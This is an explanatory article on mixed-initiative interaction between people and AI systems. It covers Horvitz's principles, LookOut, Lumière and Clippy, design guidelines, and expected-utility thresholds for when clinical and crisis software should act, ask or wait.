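# Mixed-initiative interaction between people and AI in clinical care and crisis response

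## What is mixed-initiative interaction?

Mixed-initiative interaction is joint work in which either a person or a computer system may start an action, ask a question or take over part of a task. The term comes from research on tutoring programs and computer dialogue, but the idea also applies to hospital prescribing software and to programs that monitor emergency calls.

A doctor is about to prescribe the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a woman who already takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The doctor could ask the software whether the antibiotic interacts with anything the patient takes, and the software would identify warfarin. The doctor could also enter the prescription without asking, and the software would display a warning. Or the software could order a clotting test for three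 days later and then notify the doctor.

The cases share the same medical fact but differ in who made the unrequested move. Initiative means making the next move without being asked, whether by speaking, asking, warning or acting. Software that can only answer questions leaves all the initiative with the doctor. The initiative is mixed when she can ask questions and the software can also warn her or order the test unprompted.

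A participant can have the turn without having the initiative. Traum (1997), in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, illustrates this with chess and go, where players alternate strictly but a player under threat has to use the turn to respond. The player with the initiative can use the turn to pursue their own plans. Traum offers two definitions of a mixed-initiative game. In the first, the initiative passes back and forth during play. In the second, the rules allow either player to have it, whether or not it changes hands. The second definition is more useful for clinical software because it includes a program that could have warned the doctor all morning but had no reason to, and that may have been right not to issue a warning.

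### From SCHOLAR to Allen's levels

Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the first known use of the term to 1970 and Jaime Carbonell, whose program SCHOLAR tutored students in geography. In earlier teaching programs, a teacher typed in every passage, question and expected answer, but the prepared answers were no help once a student changed the subject. SCHOLAR used a network of facts, concepts and procedures to generate its own questions and answer the student's, so Carbonell could describe a dialogue with "questions and answers from both sides". Medicine soon had its own example in GUIDON, which taught students with the rules of MYCIN, an expert system for infections.

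Researchers on dialogue then tried to work out who has the initiative at any given moment. Traum describes several attempts. Smith and Hipp fixed who had the initiative before the conversation began, but when their system was set to lead, it ignored what the user had just asked and often gave replies that made little sense. Walker and Whittaker assigned control by the form of the utterance. A question or command gives control to the speaker, and a mere prompt gives it to the listener. Traum and James Allen looked instead at obligations. A question obliges the other party to reply, and a party that ranks such obligations above its own goals will tend to follow the other's lead. They built TRAINS-93, a planning assistant for rail freight, on this principle. It gave up the initiative whenever the user tried to take it and pursued its own goals only when it owed no reply.

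Allen defined mixed-initiative interaction in general terms in 1999, in one of three essays that he, Horvitz and colleagues published together as *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. In his definition, which Jiang and Arkin quote, each party contributes what it does best and, in the most general case, the parties negotiate their roles as they work rather than deciding them beforehand.

Allen also sorted mixed initiative into levels. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) illustrates three of them, two with a telephone line for ordering pizza. The most basic is *unsolicited reporting*, in which a party supplies information out of turn. The system asks what size of pizza the caller wants, and he says he would like sausage. The system records the topping, asks about size again and later skips the question about toppings. The warfarin warning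 is a clinical example of unsolicited reporting by the machine.

At the level of the *subdialogue*, one party starts a short exchange within the main one, usually to clarify something, and then returns to the main one. The pizza system might ask the caller to clarify a reply it couldn't interpret. Similarly, if a doctor enters a daily dose of methotrexate for arthritis, prescribing software might ask whether she meant a weekly dose, since confusing the two can kill the patient.

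In *negotiated* initiative, the most sophisticated of the three types, the parties discuss who should lead. In an example that Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted from O. Henry, a husband and wife both have exciting news, and he asks whether she wants to go first. In a clinic, a program might offer to draft a discharge letter, and the doctor might accept but choose to write the paragraph on diagnosis herself.

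Many working systems give each side a fixed share of the lead instead of negotiating it. In the TRAINS work, as Traum describes it, the user led while the two parties set the goal, because only the user knew the goal. The system led when they checked the finished plan, because it had the travel times and information about any obstacles. The task didn't determine who should lead while they made the plan, and the researchers gave that phase to the user.

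Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite Novick and Sutton's warning that turn-taking in a hardwired order is not mixed initiative, so a program that walks a patient through forty intake questions does not qualify, even if its wording is conversational. Ferguson and Allen (2005) set a stricter standard in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, where "true" mixed initiative requires that the goals themselves can come from either the user or the system. The warfarin warning serves the doctor's existing goal of treating the patient safely. Software that proposed using the same visit to deal with an overdue cancer screening would be introducing its own goal.

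### Leading the conversation and leading the task

A participant can lead a conversation without leading the task. Chu-Carroll and Brown illustrate this in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* with a student who wants to take a language processing course to meet a seminar requirement and asks an adviser for the teacher's name. If the adviser just names the teacher, the student keeps the lead. If she replies that the student lacks a prerequisite, she takes the *dialogue initiative*, because she now determines what they are talking about. If she adds that the student should take distributed programming instead, she takes the *task initiative* as well, because she is now proposing what to do.

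The same distinction applies to the warfarin case. When the software only issues a warning, it takes the initiative in the conversation. When it also recommends another antibiotic or orders a clotting test by itself, it takes some initiative in the treatment too.

One participant can lead the conversation while the other leads the task. Chu-Carroll and Brown measured how often this happened by labelling every turn in a set of rail-planning dialogues between two people, one playing the system and the other the manager. The manager led both the conversation and the task in 69.8% of turns, and the "system" led both in 3.5%. In 26.3%, the "system" led the conversation while the manager led the task, so a single label for who was in charge would have misdescribed about a quarter of the turns.

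The labels are less reliable than those percentages suggest. When three people coded a sample of the dialogues, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. Perfect agreement would be 1, and researchers commonly want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown attribute some of the shortfall to the statistic, which is unreliable when one answer dominates. Even so, careful readers with a transcript disagreed about who was leading the task, so a claim that an AI "took the lead" in a consultation needs a stated criterion.

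The same work lists cues that tend to shift initiative. Some are obvious, such as "Any suggestions?" or a silence at the end of an utterance. Others depend on the listener finding a fault in the speaker's proposal, using knowledge that the speaker lacks or has overlooked. Most clinical warnings work this way. A model that tracked such cues predicted who would lead the task in the next turn with 99.1% accuracy, and who would lead the conversation with 87.8% accuracy. Always guessing that the manager would lead the task would have been right in about 96% of turns, so the model improved on that guess by only about three percentage points.

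### Direct manipulation against interface agents

In the 1990s researchers disagreed about whether software should have any initiative at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records two public debates on the question. Ben Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, a term he had coined in 1982, in which the user points at things on a screen, sees the effect within a tenth of a second and can undo it. His main argument was that users who operate everything themselves can also take responsibility for what happens.

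He also thought that people with a good display would see things no programmer had planned for. One of his examples plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The plot showed strange lines, which turned out to be drug arrests from a single county on a single day. Another display, LifeLines, laid out a young person's whole case history on one screen, and his laboratory was adapting it for medical records. The juvenile-justice version showed a mention of suicide risk on the overview, which is a serious answer to the problem of missed warnings but works only if somebody looks at the screen.

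Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for *interface agents*, which are programs that learn a user's habits, keep running while the user does other things, and offer information or act without being asked. When one of her group's agents detected an e-mail, it would bring up earlier messages from the same sender in case the user had forgotten to reply. Maes argued that people had more to keep track of than they could manage, and that overloaded people delegate. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want somebody else to repair it.

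By the end of the debate, Shneiderman and Maes were closer than its billing suggested. Maes called the approaches complementary and agreed that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt beneath the surface as long as the behaviour users saw stayed predictable. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to their choice of problems, since he designed for professionals with orderly data and she designed for untrained people using the disorderly web. Clinicians are professionals who must answer for their decisions, which favours Shneiderman's approach, but they also have too much to watch, which favours Maes's.

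In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed resolving the dispute by combining automated services with direct manipulation. He set out principles for doing this and illustrated them with LookOut, a program for scheduling meetings. Horvitz had worked on medical software before LookOut. His publication list, *Human-AI Interaction & Collaboration*, includes a 1989 paper on Pathfinder, a diagnostic system for pathologists, and a 1995 paper on hands-free decision support.

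### Why "human in the loop" is a different idea

A system has a human in the loop if a person takes part somewhere, regardless of who acts first. Suppose a program reads every chest X-ray overnight and a radiologist signs the reports in the morning. The program always acts first and the radiologist always responds. With a reference tool that only answers questions, the person always acts first. Both systems have a human in the loop, but neither is mixed-initiative. *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (Holter and El-Assady, 2024) treats who acts first as part of "agency", meaning who decides how to proceed and who is responsible for the decisions.

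Jiang and Arkin, who write about robots in disaster response, set a strict condition: an initiative is mixed only when each party has the authority to seize it from the other. They divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, list the phases that each party may lead, and count the overlap:

span of mixed initiative = | I_human ∩ I_robot |

The span runs from 0 to 3. If a doctor chooses the aim and the dose and an infusion pump delivers the drug, the span is 0, even though the two are plainly working together. Jiang and Arkin complain that many robot systems described as mixed-initiative let the operator take over from the robot but never the reverse.

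Current work with language models often uses the term more loosely. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that suggests ways to reorganise a long conversation, such as splitting off a side topic, but makes the changes only if the user approves them. This would hardly count under Jiang and Arkin's condition, since the AI cannot seize the initiative. The looser usage suits medicine better. Alerts also leave the decision to the doctor, but they change what the doctor does next, and a definition that excluded them would exclude most of what clinical software does unasked.

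### Clinical and crisis settings

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a program that checks the patient's prescriptions against a drug handbook. The handbook alone does not qualify. The software's most familiar unprompted action is the alert. An *interruptive alert* blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but she can ignore a *passive alert*, such as a coloured flag beside a drug's name. If she dismisses an alert or acts against its advice, she *overrides* it and takes back the initiative. An override is not necessarily a mistake, since the doctor in the warfarin case, for example, may already have arranged the clotting test.

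In that example, the user of the software is the doctor and the person at risk is the patient. In crisis work, the user and the person at risk are further apart. In a disaster, the user is a responder, often one who steers a robot from a safe distance, and the person at risk may be under rubble and unaware that the robot exists. Jiang and Arkin note that the first 48 hours are crucial for finding victims and that responders can go days without sleep. Both are reasons to let the machine take over at times. However, radio links fail in such places, and the only robot lost in the World Trade Center response was a wireless one.

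On an emergency call, the software's user is the call-taker, the caller may be a relative or a passer-by, and the patient may be unable to speak. Software that prompts the call-taker to ask about breathing depends on what a frightened caller can see.

In a suicidal crisis, who uses the software depends on the service. On a crisis line the user is a counsellor, and the person at risk is at the other end of the call or chat. With a chatbot the person at risk is usually the user, but may be a friend the user is worried about. *Escalation* means bringing in another person or service because someone may be in danger. On a crisis line, software can suggest escalation to the counsellor, who can override the suggestion. A chatbot that escalates by itself acts directly on the user, who may have asked it not to.

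## What are Horvitz's twelve principles?

Horvitz's twelve principles are rules for designing software that sometimes acts without being asked. He wrote them to address faults he saw in 1990s interface agents. The agents guessed badly at what users wanted, acted at bad moments and took too little account of the drawbacks and benefits of acting. They also gave users too few ways to direct them or correct the results. His scheduling program, LookOut, makes the principles easier to follow.

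### LookOut, the calendar assistant

LookOut ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. Without it, a user who received an email about a meeting had to open the calendar, find the day, type in the times and give the meeting a name. LookOut tried to do all of this by itself or after a single click.

When the user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to estimate from the text the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule something. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, depending on that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks.

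When it went ahead, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, counting from the day the sender wrote it, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it couldn't identify a day with confidence, it displayed the whole week, so the user only had to pick a slot instead of undoing a wrong guess.

Users could choose how much initiative LookOut had. In manual mode it acted only when they clicked its icon. They could also set the icon to display a red check mark whenever LookOut would have acted in an automatic mode, and hovering over the icon showed a summary of the intended action. This let a cautious user judge the program's guesses before relying on them. A hospital could similarly test a new alert by recording when it would have fired, without showing it to anyone.

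In the basic automatic mode, LookOut opened and filled in the calendar windows unprompted and asked its questions in ordinary dialog boxes. In the spoken mode, an animated character asked questions aloud and LookOut listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't reply, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz modeled this on a "courteous butler" who notices when somebody is too busy to answer. The length of the wait depended on how likely the user was to want help, and a "hmmm" from the user extended it.

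### The principles in plain words

The clinical and crisis examples below are hypothetical and do not come from Horvitz.

Automation should offer *value* beyond what users can easily do themselves. Prescribing software does this when it calculates a child's dose from her weight, but not when it repeats the weight already on the screen. Designers should also have the software weigh the *costs, benefits and uncertainties* of acting. A small chance of a fatal bleed may be worth interrupting a doctor for, even if a near-certain but mild stomach upset is not.

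Software often can't tell what the user is trying to do, so it should *treat the user's goal as uncertain*. A doctor who opens a patient's record may be about to prescribe, or she may only want a phone number. Where the uncertainty matters, the software can *ask*, but the designer should consider the risk of bothering her for nothing. If she prescribes a second blood-pressure tablet, asking whether it replaces the first or adds to it is worth the interruption, because her answer changes the treatment.

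The system should also time its help to suit *the user's attention*. A reminder about an overdue vaccination can wait until the doctor has finished calculating a dose of morphine.

Software that works from guesses will sometimes act when it shouldn't, or fail to act when it should, so users need to be able to *start and stop it easily*. A call-taker might turn on live translation with one key when a caller speaks Polish, and turn it off when the caller's bilingual daughter takes the phone. Designers should also *limit the harm from poor guesses*. A suggested diagnosis code could appear in the margin of a note and fade if the doctor keeps typing. If a wrong code appeared in a box in the middle of the screen instead, she would have to click to dismiss it and might lose her train of thought.

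LookOut's week view is an example of *doing less, but correctly, when unsure*. Similarly, emergency software that cannot identify a caller's house could highlight the street instead. Users should also be able to *refine the result*. For example, a nurse might correct a machine-drafted handover summary before the next shift reads it.

The remaining three principles concern a longer working relationship. Software should *behave courteously*, so a bedside assistant should not read out an HIV result in front of visitors. It should *remember recent exchanges*, so that a nurse who has just ordered fluids for one patient can ask for "the same for bed six". It should also *keep learning by observation*. If a rheumatologist adds folic acid whenever she prescribes methotrexate, the software could start offering the two together.

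Some of these principles conflict. A question may prevent a wrong action, but it takes up the user's attention. Software that keeps learning becomes harder to predict, and predictability was what Shneiderman most wanted to protect. Horvitz does not rank the principles. In practice, designers have to settle many of the conflicts using the principle on costs and benefits, because it covers whether a question or a delay is worthwhile.

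### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Several of these ideas came from Lumière, a Microsoft project that began in 1993 and tried to use people's on-screen behaviour to infer what they needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early experiment in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks in Excel while human experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The advice appeared to come from an experimental help system.

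The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and their bad advice distracted users. Users took it seriously even though they knew the system was experimental, and they would start trying out the feature it mentioned. The expert then took this as a sign that the guess had been right and sent more advice like it. Clinical software could make the same mistake if it treated a doctor's response to a wrong suggestion as proof that she had wanted it. With practice, the experts offered advice more sparingly, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x").

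The Excel prototype that followed covered about 40 problems. It calculated how likely the user was to have each one and, separately, how likely the user was to want help at that moment. When the second probability passed a threshold set by the user, a small window opened and offered help. In one demonstration, this happened after the user had searched several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and paused. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a short apology and closed. The window also had a "volume control" for raising or lowering the threshold.

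In January 1997 Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant, whose best-known character was the paper clip Clippy. The Assistant drew on Lumière but left out much of it. Horvitz and colleagues explain that it kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate the user's skill. It used only a few simple, recent actions instead of patterns over time, and when a user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing. It also did not use the probability that the user needed help, or the expected value of helping, to decide when to offer it. Users saw the results of the inference only when they asked for help.

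Yet the Assistant did interrupt people with tips they hadn't requested. These tips came from fixed rules, not from an estimate of whether the user would welcome help. Horvitz explains on his web page *Lumiere Project* that the Office team added the rules, which were fairly simple. When the researchers heard of this plan, they worried that it would distract users. They hoped that later versions would use their probabilistic method, along with windows that users did not have to dismiss.

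Horvitz had a reason to distance his research from an unpopular product, but the 1998 paper had already listed the product's omissions, without complaint, when the Assistant was about a year old. Microsoft's blog post *More about learning from the past* concedes that the press "nearly universally panned" the Assistant, although some users wrote to say they loved it. This reception doesn't show that Lumière's full design was better, since Office 97 users never had it for comparison. But it is weak evidence against software that estimates whether an interruption is welcome, because the Assistant didn't do that.

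### The 2019 guidelines

Twenty years after the LookOut paper, Horvitz helped draw up a broader list. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) collected 168 recommendations from industry, public articles and research papers, and reduced them to 18 guidelines. They say eight of these correspond to Horvitz's principles. Judging by the wording, the eight cover timing, social norms, starting the system, dismissing it, correcting it, doing less when in doubt, remembering recent interactions and learning from behaviour.

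Most of the additions concern what users know about the system and how much they can control it. The system should make clear what it can do and how often it may be wrong, explain why it acted, and notify users when its abilities change. Horvitz's twelve principles include nothing specific about explanations or error rates. This is a serious gap for clinicians, because how much weight they should give a warning depends on its positive predictive value, the share of such warnings that are correct.

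Amershi and colleagues excluded the principle of weighing costs and benefits because they wanted guidelines that a designer could check by inspecting the interface, and this principle depends on decisions made inside the model. The exclusion is reasonable for a checklist, but it means a product could score well on all 18 guidelines and still interrupt too often.

The researchers also started with a separate guideline on falling back to a human where appropriate. They merged it into the guideline on doing less when in doubt after finding few examples in the products they inspected. A shopping site rarely needs to pass a customer to a person, but in a crisis service, escalation may be the most important thing the software can do. The researchers expected that high-risk fields, such as robot-assisted surgery, might need their own guidelines.

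To test the list, 49 people who worked in or studied interface design looked for examples in 20 popular products, including navigation apps, email filters and music services. Activity trackers were the closest of these to healthcare. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 313 examples of a product following a guideline and 277 of a product breaking one. The exercise showed that designers could recognise the guidelines across many kinds of product, but it did not measure whether people worked better or more safely with products that followed them.

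Later work by Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, came closer to that question by comparing how users perceived a product when it applied a guideline and when it violated one. The comparison provides evidence about users' opinions, which may differ from their performance. Microsoft describes the list as "evidence-based best practices" on its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* web page, which could easily lead a hospital to expect evidence about outcomes.

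### Help on demand or after a pause

There is even less evidence for the original twelve principles. Horvitz argued for all of them and built most of them into LookOut, but the only user data in his 1999 paper are records of how long several people spent on a message before turning to the calendar. The paper reports no trial comparing people who had LookOut with people who did not. Two of the principles are supported by the Lumière experiment, in which even human experts were unsure of users' goals and their poor guesses caused problems.

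A more recent paper, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), examines when help arrives and who starts it. In its experiment, 66 people solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a red car can get out. They were randomly assigned to three groups of 22. One group could press a button for help at any time and choose how many moves the AI would make. Another chose a number of seconds before each puzzle, and the AI stepped in if they did nothing for that long. The third group had no help. Each player began every puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for every move the AI made.

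The AI found the shortest solution from any position, so both forms of help were equally good. The button and timer groups did not differ significantly in progress, wasted moves or money left. Both groups wasted fewer moves than the people without help but got no further with the puzzles, and the timer group finished with significantly less money than the unaided group. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a modest difference between the button and the timer.

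Luo and colleagues emphasise that the timer group had a better opinion of the AI. On a seven-point scale, that group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 on average, against 4.1 in the button group, and the quality of its help at 4.8 against 3.8. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.097 and 0.063) until the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had got. The form of help may have influenced both of these factors, which makes the adjusted results hard to interpret. Four of the 15 adjusted comparisons were significant. A preference for the timer is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

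The pauses may be more informative. In the button group, the pause before a request for help was longer than about 92% of the same person's other pauses in that puzzle. Lumière also treated a pause as a sign that someone might want help, and it was a good sign in this task. It would be less reliable in a clinic, where a doctor who stops typing may be stuck or may be listening to the patient. Lumière's model allowed for this ambiguity by including distraction as another possible cause of a pause. The puzzle timer didn't need to, because people lost money as time passed and had little reason to stop except to think.

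The participants decided in advance when someone would need help, by setting the timer. The experiment therefore did not test whether a machine can make that judgement itself.

### Principles that depend on cheap mistakes

At most, LookOut drafted an appointment that the user could change or discard, so a mistake wasted only a few seconds of the user's time. Some clinical work is similar, such as drafting a letter for a doctor to sign. Giving a drug intravenously is different because nobody can take back the dose.

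A system that withdraws when ignored makes sense if silence means the user is busy. But if someone who has mentioned suicide stops replying, the silence may be a reason to do more. A question barely interrupts a person reading email, but during a cardiac arrest it can delay chest compressions. Making warnings easy to dismiss is also riskier when the stakes are higher, because a doctor can dismiss a correct warning as quickly as a wrong one.

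Doing less when unsure works only if the smaller action is useful and safe. A calendar's week view still helps someone arrange a meeting, but half the necessary dose of an antibiotic may fail to treat the infection. The user can refine the result only if she notices the error in time to correct it, and automation bias makes that less likely.

Learning by observation may be the hardest principle to carry over. LookOut counted a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon afterwards, so it received quick feedback on a common, harmless decision. Harm from a missed drug interaction is rarer and may appear days later in another department. Software that learned from overrides instead would pick up clinicians' habits, including dismissing warnings they should have read.

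The principle of weighing costs and benefits applies even when mistakes are serious, because the calculation includes the harm a mistake would do. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give that harm. LookOut let its users set the values themselves, which was fair because they were the ones who suffered from its bad guesses. But if a doctor adjusts an alert to suit her own tolerance for interruptions, the patient bears much of the risk.

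## How can a system decide whether to act, ask or wait?

Horvitz turned his principle of weighing benefits against harms into a calculation. The software estimates the probability that the user wants a service and acts if that probability is above the *action threshold*. The threshold depends on how much good a wanted action does and how much harm an unwanted one does.

### The threshold for acting

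Suppose prescribing software can order a clotting test for a patient on warfarin. The doctor either wants the test (G, for goal) or does not (¬G), and the software either orders it (A, for action) or does nothing (¬A). Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes a *utility*, a number for how good it is:

- u(A,G): the software orders a test that the doctor wants.
- u(A,¬G): the software orders a test that she doesn't want.
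- u(¬A,G): the software does nothing, although she wants the test.
- u(¬A,¬G): the software does nothing, and she doesn't want the test.

Let p be the probability that she wants the test, given the evidence the software has. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

EU(wait) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

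Two abbreviations simplify the comparison. B is the gain from acting when the doctor wants the action, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). C is the loss from acting when she doesn't, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

EU(act) − EU(wait) = p × B − (1 − p) × C

The software should act when this difference is positive. The difference is zero when p × B = (1 − p) × C, and solving for p gives the threshold:

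p* = C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the software should act when p is above 0.5. If B is nine times as large as C, the threshold drops to 0.1. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so nobody has to decide what a utility of 0.6 means on its own.

The threshold changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which increases C and raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, which increases B and lowers the threshold. A doctor leading a resuscitation is both absorbed and in a hurry, so the software can't determine which way to move the threshold just from knowing that she is busy.

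Designers can also choose a threshold directly, without writing down any utilities, but Horvitz points out that their choice still implies some. Rearranging the formula gives B/C = (1 − p*)/p*, so a hospital that sets a sepsis alert to fire at a probability of 5% is implicitly treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Adding a question

The software can also ask the doctor whether she wants the test. Asking is usually a little worse than ordering a test she wants, because she has to answer first, but it is usually much better than ordering one she doesn't want. The utilities below are illustrative.

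| | Doctor wants the test | Doctor doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 |
| Act | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Without the option of asking, B is 1 and C is 0.6, so p* is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375.

With that option, the same formula gives two thresholds. Compared with waiting, asking gains 0.8 if the doctor wants the test and loses 0.1 if she doesn't, so it becomes worthwhile when the probability that she wants it reaches 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Compared with asking, acting gains 0.2 if she wants the test and loses 0.5 if she doesn't, so it becomes worthwhile at 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The software should wait below 0.11, ask between 0.11 and 0.71, and act above 0.71. At a probability of 0.5, waiting has an expected utility of 0.5, acting 0.7 and asking 0.85.

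Horvitz gives a question a fixed value and leaves out what happens after the reply. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds that step in a method for robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. The robot executes an instruction, refuses it or asks about it, and if it asks, it then chooses between executing and refusing after the person replies. Derner sets the penalty at 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 0.95), refuses it when that probability is below 0.4, and asks otherwise. In tests on written instructions, the method executed none of the 142 unsafe ones.

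People seem to weigh similar things when they decide whether to ask. In the experiments behind *Act or Clarify?* (2026), people's choices depended on how uncertain they were and on the relative downsides of the available actions. A model based on expected regret, meaning how much worse an action might turn out than the best one, fitted their choices better than simpler rules about uncertainty or downsides. That work concentrated on the downsides of failing to ask, but asking can also have serious downsides in an emergency.

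### When a question costs time

Suppose the doctor is slow to answer, and the delay cuts the value of asking from 0.8 to 0.5 when she wants the test. Asking is now better than waiting once the probability that she wants the test exceeds 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and acting is better than asking above 0.5/1.0, or 0.50. The range in which the system should ask shrinks from 0.11–0.71 to 0.17–0.50.

Between 0.50 and 0.71, the software should now act where it would previously have asked. Less intuitively, it should stay silent between 0.11 and 0.17, because a slow question does less good for a doctor who wants the test but still bothers one who doesn't.

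Waiting may also become more harmful in an emergency. If the utility of waiting when action is needed falls from 0 to −1, asking becomes worthwhile once the probability that action is needed reaches about 0.06, even with the delay. Urgency can therefore justify asking more often when that probability is low and less often when it is high.

It doesn't justify every quick action, though. Suppose the software could start a drug infusion instead of ordering a test, and that giving the drug wrongly had a utility of −4 instead of 0.4. Even with the slow question, the software should not act without asking unless the probability was above about 0.91.

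In an emergency, a system should not delay a safe action while waiting for an answer. Emergency-call software could alert an ambulance crew while the call-taker was still asking about the patient's breathing, as long as somebody could cancel the alert. This would fall outside Horvitz's three options because it would combine acting and asking.

### Choosing the moment

The rule described so far compares acting now with not acting. A user may want help, but not yet, so Horvitz separately studied when LookOut's users were ready for it.

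His timing records showed that users waited longer before turning to the calendar when a message was longer. The preferred delay roughly followed a *sigmoid*, or S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelling off as messages got longer. One user's plotted data covered messages of up to about 2,500 bytes and delays of up to about ten seconds.

LookOut used a timing model from these studies by default, but it could also fit a new one to a user's behaviour or wait for a fixed time that the user chose. Horvitz describes two ways to combine such a model with the decision rule. A designer can make the utilities depend on time, so that the value of offering help changes while the user reads. More simply, the software can decide whether help is worthwhile and then wait to offer it until the user is probably ready.

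Message length was a convenient clue to when a user would be ready for help, because longer messages take longer to read. Horvitz planned to examine others, including how complicated the dates in a message were. A hospital would need different clues, since the length of a patient's record is a poor guide to whether the doctor is ready for a warning.

In the Shuttle control room at NASA, delay was far more dangerous. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe Vista, a system for flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, continuing could destroy it or even the whole Shuttle. Stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The expected utility of an action therefore depended on when the engineers took it:

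EU(A, t) = sum over all possible faults H of p(H | evidence) × u(A, H, t)

Here t is the delay before the action. An action that is best after five seconds may be useless after a minute.

The computer already had all the sensor readings and could easily display more of them, but the engineers needed time to read them. Horvitz and Barry therefore defined the value of showing an extra piece of information as how much it would improve the engineer's decision, judged against all the evidence in the computer. Information that would not change the decision had zero value. They then accounted for the harm caused by the time spent reading it.

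Suppose a doctor is treating a patient in shock, and a hospital display could show her the patient's old heart scans. Seeing them would raise the expected utility of her decision from 0.70 to 0.80, but the time spent reading them would lower it by 0.15. The display should leave them out but still let her open them herself, just as Vista's users could open any information manually.

With help from people who trained the engineers, Horvitz and Barry also modelled what a trainee would believe after seeing particular readings. They could then estimate which display would lead that trainee to the best action. By the same reasoning, a first-year doctor and a consultant might need different displays for the same patient.

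A version of Vista went into service at Mission Control in 1993. It displayed possible faults in order of likelihood and possible actions in order of expected utility. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic but give no figures on whether engineers made faster or better decisions.

### Wanting help and needing it

LookOut had to infer what its user wanted, and Vista had to infer what was wrong with an engine. Clinical software has to infer both what its user wants and what is wrong with a patient, so p can refer to the probability of either.

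Software can be trained on whether doctors accept warnings, to estimate what doctors want, or on patients' later diagnoses, to estimate who is ill. The two approaches can give opposite advice about the same patient, because doctors sometimes dismiss correct warnings.

The most useful probability for deciding whether to warn staff is the chance that a warning would improve the patient's treatment. A patient may very probably be bleeding internally, but a warning adds nothing if the surgeon is already on the way. Another patient may have only a small chance of a bleed, but a warning could save his life if nobody has considered it. This criterion is close to Horvitz and Barry's idea that information has no value if it leaves the decision unchanged. The chance that a warning would help is harder to estimate than the chance of illness, because the software has to predict what the staff would do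 without the warning.

### Whose utilities count?

LookOut's users set the utilities only for themselves, but a clinical warning affects several parties. The patient suffers if the software misses an illness, and may also suffer from unnecessary tests. The clinician loses time to false alarms and may be blamed for ignoring a correct one. The hospital pays for staff and beds, which other patients also need.

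A patient and a hospital can disagree about whether to do a scan even when they agree on the probability of a serious bleed. In a hypothetical case, both put that probability at 10%. If the patient considers a missed bleed 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, her threshold for scanning is 5%, so she would want the scan. If the hospital considers it only four times as bad, its threshold is 20%, so it would not offer one. Better prediction would not settle the disagreement, because they differ on how bad a missed bleed is compared with an unnecessary scan.

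Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, including Horvitz, apply this reasoning to emergency triage, the decision about who needs urgent care, in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026). They argue that no set of utilities is right everywhere, since a crowded city emergency department and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs. But a language model given no instructions about the trade-off still makes one.

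Researchers asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then calculated how many times worse a missed emergency would have to be than an unnecessary referral to best explain the recommendations. This ratio varied between models and with the amount of reasoning a model used. A hospital that reduced the amount of reasoning to save money could change its triage policy without realising it.

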